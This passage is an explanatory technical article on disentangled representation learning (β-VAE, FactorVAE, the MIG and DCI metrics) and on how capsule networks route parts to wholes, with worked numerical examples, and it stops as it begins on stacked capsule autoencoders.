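# Capsule networks and architectural routes to disentangled representations

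## What disentanglement means and two ways to seek it

A neural network processes an image by turning it, layer by layer, into lists of numbers, each of which is called a representation of the image, or a code for it. A code is disentangled if the separate causes of the image (which object it shows, where, how large, in what colour) sit in separate parts of the list, so that each part reflects one cause. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Some methods encourage it with a penalty in the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. Others build the separation into the network's architecture, as capsule networks do by devoting a group of neurons to each object or part of an object. Researchers hope that either approach will let a person read the network's internal state more or less directly.

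### One image, two codes

Each image in an example collection shows one coloured square on a black canvas. The images differ in the square's horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. Each of these independent properties is called a factor of variation. If every factor is scaled from −1 to 1, with left, bottom, small and blue at the lower end, a small red square at the upper left has the values −0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and 1.0. Here are two codes for this image and how each changes when the square moves to the right.

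| Image | Disentangled code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Small red square, upper left | −0.8, 0.8, −0.6, 1.0 | 0.2, −1.6, −0.2, 0.0 |
| Same square, upper right | 0.8, 0.8, −0.6, 1.0 | 1.0, −0.8, 0.6, 0.8 |

Each number in the entangled code is half the sum of the four factor values, with a different pattern of plus and minus signs. The move changes one coordinate of the disentangled code and all four of the entangled one. The entangled code still contains all the information. For example, adding its four numbers and halving the result gives the horizontal position. A later layer could work from either code, so the difference matters only to someone who wants to know what a single coordinate stands for.

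In a disentangled representation, as usually defined, single units respond to changes in single factors and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, which goes back to Yoshua Bengio and co-authors. It is informal, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) notes that the field has not agreed on a formal one. A looser version gives each factor a group of coordinates instead of just one. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) associates single coordinates with fine-grained factors in simple synthetic images, and whole vectors with coarse factors, such as a person's identity, in real images.

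Two further terms describe how a code reacts when the input changes. Write E for the encoder, the part of the network that produces the code, and T for some change to the image, such as a shift to the right. The code is equivariant to T if there is a fixed operation T′ on codes such that

$$E(T x) = T' E(x)$$

for every image x. It is invariant to T if T′ does nothing, so that E(Tx) = E(x). Liu, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain*, illustrate the pair with a network that draws a box around a brain tumour. When the tumour sits elsewhere in the scan, the box should move with it (equivariance). When the scan comes from a different machine, the box should stay put (invariance).

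Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, argue that a properly disentangled and informative code automatically has both properties. When the object shifts, the position coordinates change with it and the rest stay constant. The reverse does not hold, because the entangled code in the table is also equivariant. The move to the right adds 0.8 to every coordinate, whatever else the image shows. A network can therefore track position perfectly even when its coordinates cannot be interpreted individually.

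### Separating factors and separating objects

Suppose the image also contains a large blue circle at the lower right. Colour, size and position now need two values each, and the code has to record which values belong to the same object. The list "red, blue, small, large" is not enough to tell whether the square or the circle is red. The code therefore has to separate the objects of a scene, or the parts of an object, as well as the factors of each one. A network could do either without the other. It could give the square and the circle a vector each but still mix size and colour within both vectors, or it could have a perfectly disentangled code for one object but no way to represent a second.

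The literature often treats the two kinds of separation as one. Wang and colleagues count both capsule networks and object-centric learning (methods that assign a vector to each object) as disentangled representation learning. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* instead treats disentanglement in the usual sense, into independent features, as one kind of decomposition among others, such as clusters and hierarchies. This broader framing seems clearer, because someone trying to interpret a network would use the two separations to answer different questions.

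When factors are separate, an interpreter can ask which property a decision depends on. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a small green apple. If shape has its own coordinates, a simple classifier that relies on shape will work equally well for big apples and red ones, and anyone can check from its weights that it ignores size and colour. When objects are separate, an interpreter can ask which object in the picture the decision came from, and whether the network grouped the pixels as a person would. A doctor checking a tumour detector may want to know this more than which property the decision depends on.

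### A penalty in the loss

Most penalty-based methods start from an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short code z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. With a suitable decoder, either code in the table above can produce the same copy, so reconstruction error alone does not favor the disentangled code.

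A variational autoencoder (VAE) puts noise in between. For each coordinate j the encoder outputs a mean μ<sub>j</sub> and a spread σ<sub>j</sub>, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. A second term in the loss pulls this distribution towards a fixed reference, the prior, which has mean 0 and spread 1 in every coordinate and no dependence between coordinates. The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues multiplies the second term by a number β. As a quantity to minimise, the loss is

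$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] \;+\; \beta \, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for image x, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image, and p(z) is the prior. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and for normal distributions it has a simple form:

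$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

The penalty on a coordinate is zero if its mean is 0 and its spread is 1 for every image, but such a coordinate is pure noise and carries no information. For an image that gives a coordinate a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), which the loss multiplies by β. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE.

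Why should a larger β push the coordinates towards independence? Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, give the clearest account. Averaged over the data, the KL term splits exactly into two:

$$I(x;z) + D_{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

In the second part, q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The prior has independent coordinates, so pulling q(z) towards it makes the code's coordinates less dependent on each other, which is the desired effect. The first part is the mutual information between image and code, or how much information the code holds about the image. A large β reduces this too, which makes the copies blurry. Kim and Mnih note that if β is too high, the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors.

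Higgins and colleagues note that coordinates can be independent without being disentangled. Older techniques such as principal component analysis produce independent coordinates that generally do not line up with the factors. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, offer a hypothesis about why β-VAE does better. Different factors contribute different amounts to the reconstruction, so an efficient code describes some more precisely than others. The encoder can only set its noise separately for each coordinate, so two factors that need different precision are best encoded in different coordinates.

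Two of their experiments are relevant to this hypothesis. In the first, the images showed a blurred dot at varying horizontal and vertical positions. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four coordinates, with sudden jumps in between, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. In the second, they gave a simplified model the true factors of some simple shapes and slowly raised the amount of information it could transmit from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only position. It added scale at about 6 nats, then shape, and finally rotation, which was visible in the reconstructions at 23.8 nats. This result supports the claim that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. It supports the rest of the hypothesis less strongly, because the model did not have to separate the factors itself.

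The method also requires choosing β. Higgins and colleagues used 250 for photographs of celebrities, 20 for rendered faces and 5 for chairs. They found no way to compute the best value directly. Although the method trains without labels, they proposed choosing β either with a score that needs some labels or by visual inspection.

Two related methods put the extra penalty only on the total correlation, which measures how far q(z) is from a distribution with the same marginals but independent coordinates. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds this penalty to the ordinary VAE loss and estimates the total correlation with an extra network. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces β-TCVAE, which splits the KL term into three parts and raises the weight of the total correlation alone, without an extra network. For both methods, a low total correlation is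 meaningful only if the input can still be reconstructed well from the code, because, as Kim and Mnih warn, a code of pure noise also has a total correlation of zero.

### Separation in the architecture

An inductive bias is anything in the architecture, loss, optimiser or data that makes training more likely to reach some solutions than others that fit equally well. Both the layout of the network and penalties like the ones above are inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues proved that without inductive biases in both the model and the data, no method is guaranteed to find a disentangled code from unlabelled data.

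The oldest architectural example is probably the convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image. When the image shifts, the layer's output shifts with it, apart from effects at the border. This holds before any training and for images unlike anything in the training set. Liu and colleagues contrast the two approaches within one family of image generators. InfoGAN adds a loss term that rewards a link between certain inputs and the generated image. A later design by Tero Karras and colleagues has no such term. Instead, it feeds style variables into every layer of the generator, so that different layers control different levels of detail, from overall shape to texture.

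In practice, a penalty competes with the rest of the loss. If less independence allows a more accurate reconstruction, training will reduce independence by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight. An architectural constraint involves no such trade-off, but it usually fixes only how the code is divided into parts and how information passes between them. Training still determines what each part represents. A network with one vector per object can mix size and colour within each vector, or split one object across two vectors. Whether the parts represent what the designer intended has to be tested for every architecture.

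The two approaches are less distinct than their names suggest. Burgess and colleagues argue that β-VAE's coordinates line up with the factors because the encoder sets its noise separately for each coordinate. That is a design decision about the encoder, and raising β only makes it take effect.

### Two scores for a code

The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, is one of several metrics for comparing methods. For each factor, it measures how much information each coordinate contains about that factor, as a fraction of the factor's entropy, and subtracts the second-highest fraction from the highest. The score is the average of these gaps. A score of 1 means that each factor can be determined completely from one coordinate, with no information about it in any other coordinate.

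DCI, from Eastwood and Williams, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its first step is to train a regressor (a model that predicts numbers) to recover each factor from the code, and to record how important each coordinate was for each prediction. The disentanglement score of coordinate i is

$$D_i = 1 - H(P_i)$$

where P<sub>i</sub> is the way coordinate i's importance divides among the factors, and H is the entropy of that division, on a scale where an even split over all factors counts as 1. The overall score weights each coordinate by its total importance, so that unused coordinates drop out. Completeness turns the question round. For each factor it takes the division of importance among the coordinates and again subtracts the entropy from 1. Informativeness is simply the regressor's prediction error.

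A small example shows how the scores can differ. In it, the square is on the left or the right and is either red or blue, all four combinations are equally frequent, and the code has three coordinates.

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in coordinate 1, colour in 2, nothing in 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position in 1 and again in 2, colour in 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
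| Sum of position and colour in 1, difference in 2, nothing in 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Coordinate 1 takes four values, one per combination; nothing in 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, two coordinates carry equal information about position, so position's gap is 0 and the average with colour's gap of 1 is 0.5. If the regressor weights both copies equally, completeness is 0.37 for position and 1 for colour, for an average of 0.68. Disentanglement is still perfect because no coordinate responds to more than one factor.

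In the last row, the only working coordinate mixes all the factors, yet the code gets a perfect MIG score. MIG and completeness reward codes in which each factor affects few coordinates, whereas DCI disentanglement rewards codes in which each coordinate responds to one factor. Someone who wants to change the colour benefits from the first property because it narrows down which coordinates to adjust. Someone who sees a coordinate change and wants to know which factor caused it needs the second, which is arguably more basic to interpretation and is not guaranteed by a high MIG.

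The scores have other weak points. Some factors, such as angles, are circular and do not fit into one coordinate. Eastwood and Williams observed models that spread an angle over several coordinates resembling its sine and cosine, which lowers completeness even though it is not really a flaw in the code. DCI also depends on the regressor. In Eastwood and Williams's test on images of a teapot, the same code from principal component analysis scored 0.29 on disentanglement with a linear regressor and 0.50 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. An earlier metric by Higgins and colleagues, which trains a classifier to predict which factor the experimenter held constant, had a worse defect. Kim and Mnih showed a β-VAE that did not encode rotation at all and still scored 100%.

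### The data sets

MIG and DCI both require the true factor values for every image, which is why so much of the evidence comes from artificial pictures. Six data sets recur in this literature:

- MNIST: 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, labelled only with the digit.
- AffNIST: MNIST digits on a larger canvas, randomly shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared.
- MultiMNIST: pairs of overlapping MNIST digits, for testing whether a network can tell two objects apart.
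- smallNORB: grey photographs of 50 toys in five categories, from 18 horizontal angles and nine heights under six lightings.
- dSprites: 737,280 images of a white square, ellipse or heart on black, covering every combination of three shapes, six scales, 40 rotations and 32 positions in each direction.
- Shapes3D: 480,000 rendered images of one object in a room, with six factors: the object's shape, size and colour, the colours of wall and floor, and the viewing angle.

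MNIST digits also vary in slant and stroke thickness, but the dataset has no labels for either, so claims that a network has separated them on MNIST are based mostly on looking at reconstructed images.

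## How capsule networks assign parts to wholes

Capsule networks grew out of criticism of pooling, a standard step in convolutional networks. A pooling layer divides the grid of outputs from one feature detector into small blocks, often two units by two, and passes on only the largest value in each block. This saves computation and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image. But it also discards where in the block that value occurred. After several rounds of pooling, the network's representation includes the presence of a nose and a mouth but only their rough positions.

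Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce back-propagation, the standard way to train neural networks, called pooling "a big mistake" because a network needs exact positions to check how the parts of an object relate to each other. The remark appears in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (Hinton, 2016), a collection of answers he had given online a year or two earlier. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, calls the typical error the Picasso problem. Networks often classify a picture as a face even when its eyes, nose and mouth have swapped places.

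Hinton conceded that overlapping blocks can preserve position, because the pattern of responses across several blocks narrows down where a feature is. In *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, an undated set of slides, Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues concede this too, but argue that convolutional networks cannot carry over what they have learned about an object's geometry to radically new viewpoints, a problem that overlap does not solve. Convolution reuses each detector at every position, but not at every angle or size. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) point out in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* that covering these other dimensions the same way would take a grid of detectors that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten steps per dimension, the two position coordinates need 100 copies of a detector, and the six numbers of a general affine transformation in the plane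 (shift, rotation, scaling and shearing) need a million.

### From the pose of a part to the pose of a whole

Hinton based his alternative on computer graphics. A graphics program stores an object as a hierarchy of parts, with a matrix for each part that gives its place in the whole. To draw the object from a new viewpoint, the program changes the matrix that relates the whole object to the viewer, then uses the stored matrices to calculate where each part goes. A capsule network is meant to do the reverse, working out the whole from the parts in the image.

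*Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011) explains how parts are assigned to wholes using the example of a mouth and a nose. The matrix T<sub>M</sub> represents the pose of the mouth, meaning its position, orientation and size in the image. A second matrix, T<sub>MF</sub>, relates the pose of a mouth to the pose of its face. The product T<sub>M</sub>T<sub>MF</sub> therefore predicts the pose of the face. The nose gives another prediction, T<sub>N</sub>T<sub>NF</sub>. If the two predictions match, the mouth and nose are in the right arrangement to form a face, and their average gives the pose of the face.

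A change of viewpoint V multiplies every pose from the left, and

$$(V T_M)\, T_{MF} = V\, (T_M T_{MF})$$

The same holds for the nose. Both predictions therefore change by the same V, so they still match if they matched before. The poses are equivariant, while the matrices T<sub>MF</sub> and T<sub>NF</sub> stay the same because they describe faces in general. In a capsule network, the poses are neuron activities and the matrices are trained weights.

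For example, suppose that the centre of a face lies three units above the mouth and one unit above the nose, where "above" and "unit" follow the orientation and size of the part. An upright mouth at (10, 5) predicts a face centred at (10, 8), and an upright nose at (10, 7) predicts the same point. Now rotate the image a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin and double its size. The mouth moves to (−10, 20) and the nose to (−14, 20), and one unit "above" becomes two units to the left. The mouth predicts (−10 − 6, 20) and the nose predicts (−14 − 2, 20), which are both (−16, 20). The predictions still agree, without any change to the weights. If the nose in the original image had been below the mouth, at (10, 3), it would have predicted (10, 4), which disagrees with the mouth's prediction.

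The full matrices also predict the orientation and size of the face, which makes an accidental match less likely. If each of six pose numbers had a one-in-ten chance of matching by accident, independently of the others, all six would match once in a million cases. Hinton (2019), in *Capsule Networks*, calls this coincidence filtering, in which a capsule responds to a few predictions that agree closely and not to the rest.

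The algebra is exact only for rigid objects. A hand has no fixed pose relative to a body, so no single matrix can map one pose to the other. The argument also assumes that the network already has the poses of the parts, but it must first infer them from pixels.

### The transforming autoencoder

The 2011 paper addresses this last problem with a network called the transforming autoencoder, which receives an image and a known shift (Δx, Δy) and has to output the shifted image. Each capsule computes a position, x and y, for an entity and the probability p that the entity is present. The designer does not have to decide what the entity is. The network adds Δx to x and Δy to y. Another set of units uses these sums to draw the capsule's contribution to the output image, which the network multiplies by p. The network uses the shift nowhere else, so the output can only be right if x and y follow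 the entity's actual position.

Hinton and colleagues trained 30 of these capsules on MNIST digits with shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. The x and y outputs moved with the image, except near the limits of the range a capsule could represent. A second version gave each capsule nine outputs, treated as a 3×3 matrix, and also learned rotation, scaling and shearing. The method can force a capsule to represent any property the trainer can change by a known amount, such as brightness. The known change is a form of supervision that the penalty-based methods do not use.

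The transforming autoencoder has only one level of capsules and does not assemble parts into wholes. Each capsule can represent only one instance of its entity at a time, a limit the later designs share.

### The 2017 network, layer by layer

The network of Sabour and colleagues needs no known shifts. It learns from labelled images and decides for itself, image by image, which parts belong to which wholes. For a 28×28 MNIST digit, it has these layers:

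| Layer | Output for one image | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 20×20 grid with 256 numbers at each position | 9×9 filters that move one pixel at a time |
| Primary capsules | 6×6 grid with 32 capsules at each position, each of 8 numbers | 9×9 filters that move two steps at a time, then squashing |
| Digit capsules | 10 capsules, one per digit, each of 16 numbers | Votes and routing |

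The first layer detects local features. An ordinary convolution then produces outputs that the network groups into eights, forming 1,152 primary capsules, which represent the lowest-level parts. Nothing in this step forces the eight numbers in a capsule to describe a position or an angle. If they do, it is because the next layer can make good use of that information.

Each primary capsule i then casts a vote for each digit capsule j. The vote is a prediction of what the digit capsule's vector should be:

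$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\, u_i$$

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the vector of the primary capsule, and W<sub>ij</sub> is a trained 16×8 matrix that corresponds to T<sub>MF</sub> above. Each image produces 11,520 votes, and the matrices contain about 1.5 million of the network's 6.8 million weights (excluding the decoder described below). Most of the other weights are in the convolution that produces the primary capsules.

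Routing decides how much each vote counts. For each pair of capsules, the network keeps a number b<sub>ij</sub>, which it sets to zero at the start of every image. A softmax turns these numbers into coupling coefficients:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

The sum runs over the digit capsules, so the coefficients of one primary capsule add up to 1. With ten digits, each coefficient starts at 0.1. The input to a digit capsule is the weighted sum of its votes:

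$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, \hat{u}_{j|i}$$

The length of a capsule's vector is supposed to be the probability that its entity is present, and the direction is supposed to describe the entity's properties. A length can exceed 1, though, and a probability cannot. The network therefore applies a squashing function, which keeps the direction and shrinks the length:

$$v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1 + \|s_j\|^2}\, \frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

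The squashing function maps an input of length 0.1 to an output of length 0.01, an input of length 1 to 0.5, and an input of length 10 to 0.99, and it leaves an input of length 0 at 0. Votes that point the same way add up to a long vector, while votes in different directions partly cancel, so a digit capsule becomes active only if enough of its votes agree.

In the last step of a pass, the network compares each vote with the result. The agreement is the scalar product of the two vectors, and the network adds it to b<sub>ij</sub>:

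$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i} \cdot v_j$$

The routing algorithm then recomputes the coupling coefficients and starts another pass. A part whose vote matches the emerging whole sends more of its output to that whole and less elsewhere, which makes the match closer. Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes. The coefficients are computed anew for each image, while the matrices W<sub>ij</sub> change only during training.

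### An example with two parts and two wholes

Suppose there are two parts and two candidate wholes, A and B, and each vector has two coordinates. Both parts vote (2, 0) for A. For B, part 1 votes (2, 0) and part 2 votes (−2, 0).

In the first pass all the b values are 0, so each part gives half its weight to each whole. The input to A is 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 0). Squashing reduces its length from 2 to 4/5 = 0.8, so the output of A is (0.8, 0). The input to B is 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (−2, 0) = (0, 0), so its output is also (0, 0). Each part's agreement with A is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 1.6, and its agreement with B is 0.

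The table gives all three passes. The second coordinate is always 0 and does not appear. Both parts have the same coefficients throughout.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b towards A | 0 | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 | 1.6 + 1.834 = 3.434 |
| b towards B | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Coefficient towards A | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 | 4.953 / (4.953 + 1) = 0.832 | 31.0 / (31.0 + 1) = 0.969 |
| Coefficient towards B | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1 − 0.832 = 0.168 | 1 − 0.969 = 0.031 |
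| Input to A | 0.50 × 2 + 0.50 × 2 = 2 | 0.832 × 2 + 0.832 × 2 = 3.328 | 0.969 × 2 + 0.969 × 2 = 3.88 |
| Output of A | 4 / 5 = 0.8 | 11.08 / 12.08 = 0.917 | 15.0 / 16.0 = 0.94 |
| Input to B | 0.50 × 2 − 0.50 × 2 = 0 | 0.168 × 2 − 0.168 × 2 = 0 | 0.031 × 2 − 0.031 × 2 = 0 |
| Output of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with A | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.917 = 1.834 | not needed |
| Agreement with B | 0 | 0 | not needed |

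The figures 4.953 and 31.0 are e<sup>1.6</sup> and e<sup>3.434</sup>, and the 1 beside them is e<sup>0</sup>. The coefficient towards A rises from 0.50 to 0.83 and then to 0.97.

In this example, routing changes the coefficients but not the conclusion, because the votes for B cancel exactly in the first pass. Routing matters more when the votes only partly disagree. Suppose that part 2 votes (0, 2) for B instead. The first input to B is then (1, 1), which squashing shortens to a length of 2/3, so B would look fairly likely without further passes. Each part's agreement with B is 0.94, compared with 1.6 for A, so the coefficient towards A rises to 0.66 and then to 0.85. The length of B's output falls from 0.67 to 0.48 to 0.16, while that of A's rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

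If the votes for A and B agree equally well, the coefficients stay at 0.50 and both wholes remain active, because the loop only amplifies existing differences in agreement.

Changes in a trained network can be much smaller than this. After 500 rounds of training on MNIST, Sabour and colleagues measured an average change in b of 0.007 on the second pass and 0.00001 on the fifth. These are averages over 11,520 links, so b could still have changed a lot on a few of them.

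### How the network trains

The main term in the loss is the margin loss. For each digit class k it is

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\ 0.9 - \|v_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1 - T_k) \max(0,\ \|v_k\| - 0.1)^2$$

where T<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if not. The total is the sum over the ten classes. A digit that is present costs nothing once its capsule reaches a length of 0.9. At 0.7, it costs 0.2² = 0.04. An absent digit costs nothing below 0.1, and at 0.3 it costs 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The factor of 0.5 keeps the absent digits, which are the large majority, from shrinking all the vectors early in training. Since each class has its own term, two digits can be present at once, which a loss that made the classes compete for a total probability of 1 would not allow.

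The margin loss depends only on the lengths of the digit capsules' vectors, so on its own it would not require their directions to describe anything. Sabour and colleagues therefore add class-conditional reconstruction. During training, the network sets every digit capsule except the correct one to zero and passes the result to a decoder of three fully connected layers, which reconstructs the image. The total loss also includes the sum of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed pixels, multiplied by 0.0005. An error of 0.5 in each of the 784 pixels would add 0.098, whereas missing a digit completely adds 0.9² = 0.81.

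The label determines which capsule the decoder reads, and so which digit it draws. The sixteen numbers in that capsule must encode the rest, such as slant, width and stroke thickness. Researchers can also use the decoder for perturbation tests, in which they change one of the numbers and redraw the digit. For images of two overlapping digits, the network redraws each digit separately from its own capsule.

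In the 2017 design, the architecture sets the division into capsules, but a loss term makes the vector encode the digit's properties. Unlike the penalty in a β-VAE, this term does not encourage the vector's coordinates to be independent.

### Matrix capsules and EM routing

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) replaced much of this design. One of its three reasons is that using a vector's length as a probability requires the squashing function, which the paper calls unprincipled and which leaves the routing loop with no sensible quantity to minimise. Another is that vectors require many weights, since a matrix that turns one 16-number vector into another has 256.

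Their second reason is that the measure of agreement, which they describe as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, barely distinguishes a good match from a very good one. The cosine is 0.985 for vectors 10 degrees apart and 0.996 for vectors 5 degrees apart. The 2017 network actually uses the scalar product, which also grows with the length of the vote. This is arguably another fault, because a long vote can score higher than a short one that fits better.

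In the 2018 design, a capsule has a 4×4 pose matrix M<sub>i</sub> and, separately, an activation a<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 for the probability that the entity is present. Its vote is

$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$$

where W<sub>ij</sub> is also 4×4 and so has only 16 weights. This is the same product as in the mouth-and-nose argument, and graphics programs use 4×4 matrices for exactly this purpose in three dimensions. The main network has about 310,000 weights. After an ordinary convolution come the primary capsules, two more layers of capsules that each see a small region of the layer below, and one capsule per class. The last step shares its matrices across all positions in the image. To keep location from getting lost there, the network adds the row and column of each lower capsule to two entries of its vote.

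Routing in this design is a form of clustering. Each higher capsule corresponds to a Gaussian in the 16-dimensional space of votes, with a mean and a spread for each dimension. The network fits these Gaussians with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm that alternates between two steps. At the start, each lower capsule divides its weight equally among the higher capsules.

In the M-step the coupling coefficients c<sub>ij</sub> stay fixed. Each vote counts with weight r<sub>ij</sub> = c<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>i</sub>, so parts that are probably absent have little influence. For each entry h, the network computes the weighted mean and variance of the votes:

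$$\mu_j^h = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij} V_{ij}^h}{\sum_i r_{ij}}, \qquad (\sigma_j^h)^2 = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij} (V_{ij}^h - \mu_j^h)^2}{\sum_i r_{ij}}$$

The means become the pose of the higher capsule. The network also updates the capsule's activation a<sub>j</sub>, by the rule explained below.

In the E-step the clouds stay fixed and the coefficients change:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_j\, p_j(V_{ij})}{\sum_k a_k\, p_k(V_{ik})}$$

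Here p<sub>j</sub> is the density of cloud j at the vote. A part therefore sends most of its weight to a whole that is active and whose cloud is dense at the part's vote. The network usually repeats the two steps three times.

The rule for activation comes from a comparison of two ways to describe the parts assigned to a whole. If the whole is off, each part has a fixed price. If it is on, there is a single price for the whole itself, and then a price for each vote that depends on how far the vote lies from the mean. The whole should be on if this second description is cheaper. For one entry, the price of the votes works out as

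$$\text{cost}_j^h = \left(\ln \sigma_j^h + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi\right) \sum_i r_{ij}$$

and the activation is

$$a_j = \text{logistic}\left(\lambda \left(\beta_a - \beta_u \sum_i r_{ij} - \sum_h \text{cost}_j^h\right)\right)$$

The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameters β<sub>a</sub> and β<sub>u</sub>, which determine the two fixed penalties, are learned during training, and λ increases with each iteration on a preset schedule.

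The important term in the cost is ln σ, where σ is the spread of a cluster. Each time the spread halves, the cost falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, per entry for each assigned part. With ten parts and 16 entries, the total fall is about 111. A cosine levels off as the match approaches perfection, whereas this cost keeps falling by the same amount with each halving.

The new procedure also has an objective, which the old one lacked. Hinton and colleagues show that its updates to coefficients, clouds and activations all reduce the same free energy. They also note that it takes a shortcut when measuring misfit. The principled method would map the pose of the whole back to each part through the inverse of W<sub>ij</sub> and compare the result with the part's actual pose. The network compares votes instead, which is much faster but allows votes to agree even when the whole doesn't fit the parts. For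 example, if the loop could change the matrices W<sub>ij</sub>, it could make every vote agree perfectly by setting them all to zero.

The matrices therefore learn only from the classification loss. This loss, the spread loss, penalises each wrong class whose activation comes within a margin of the correct one:

$$L = \sum_{i \neq t} \max(0,\ m - (a_t - a_i))^2$$

Here t is the correct class, and the margin m grows from 0.2 to 0.9 during training. The model has no decoder and its loss has no reconstruction term, so a researcher has to train a decoder before running a perturbation test.

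EM routing has a problem when all the votes for a whole are identical. In the example with two parts, both votes for A are the same, so the spread is 0, its logarithm is minus infinity and the density is infinite. The same happens when a whole has only one part assigned to it. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues explain that variational Bayes routing addresses this by placing prior distributions on the means and spreads of the clouds. Attention-based routing sets the coefficients with a form of attention, the mechanism that transformers (the networks behind current language models) use to weight their inputs. However, Hinton and colleagues note that in their own routing the higher units compete for each lower one, whereas in a transformer the lower units compete for the attention of a higher one.

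### What the design offers an interpreter

*Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (Renzulli, 2024) lists interpretability, robustness and awareness of pose as aims of this research, as do De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues. If a capsule network worked as intended, a person could read off a parse tree for each image. Each active capsule would be a node representing an object or part, the links would show which part belongs to which whole, and the coordinates within a capsule would give the properties of that object or part.

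In principle, capsules can represent a red square and a blue circle without confusing which color belongs to which shape, because values in the same capsule belong to the same entity. This requires assuming that each location contains at most one entity of each type, so Sabour and colleagues never put two copies of the same digit into one image. Most capsules also have no predefined meaning. The class capsules correspond to labels, but the lower capsules learn what to detect during training, and an interpreter would have to work that out from examples.

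The links between parts and wholes are probably the most distinctive feature of capsule networks. A convolutional network uses the same weights between layers for every image, whereas coupling coefficients are computed for each image and could in principle show how the network grouped its parts. However, these links may not form a tree, because each part in a tree has one parent and a softmax can spread a part's weight over several. The softmax also makes the coefficients add up to 1, so even a patch of background must be assigned to some whole. Sabour and colleagues had to add a "none of the above" option for colour photographs. A high coefficient does not prove that a part influenced the whole either, because a capsule with a very short vector contributes almost nothing wherever routing sends it. The MNIST network also has just one routed step, from 1,152 unlabelled parts directly to ten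 digits, so any tree it forms has only one level of links.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that nothing constrains the learned pose matrices to be interpretable geometric forms. In the 2017 network, for example, one can rotate the sixteen coordinates of a digit capsule in any way, apply the same rotation to the matrices that produce its votes, and undo it in the first layer of the decoder. Every length and scalar product stays the same, so the routing, the margin loss and the reconstruction do too. A capsule with slant in one coordinate and thickness in another therefore has exactly the same loss as one that mixes them across all sixteen. If some coordinates do match recognisable properties, as Sabour and colleagues report from their perturbation tests, something other than the loss must be the cause, perhaps the optimiser or the starting weights.

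EM routing is more sensitive to rotations of the pose coordinates, which change its cost because it measures the spread of votes separately for each entry of the pose matrix. Burgess and colleagues attribute the alignment in β-VAE to a similar property, separate noise for each coordinate. But EM routing's cost only favors entries on which the votes agree, and those need not match the properties a person would look for, such as position, size or angle.

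## Finding parts and objects without labels

The capsule networks of 2017 and 2018 learn from class labels. A label gives the digit in an image, but not which strokes belong to it or, in a larger scene, how many objects there are. Some later designs learn without labels, mainly by reconstructing images. Their designers have to arrange the encoder and decoder so that dividing an image into sensible parts and objects is the easiest way to reconstruct it.

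### Stacked capsule autoencoders

In the earlier capsule networks, each part predicts the pose of the whole. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) reversed this by using the whole to predict the poses of its parts.

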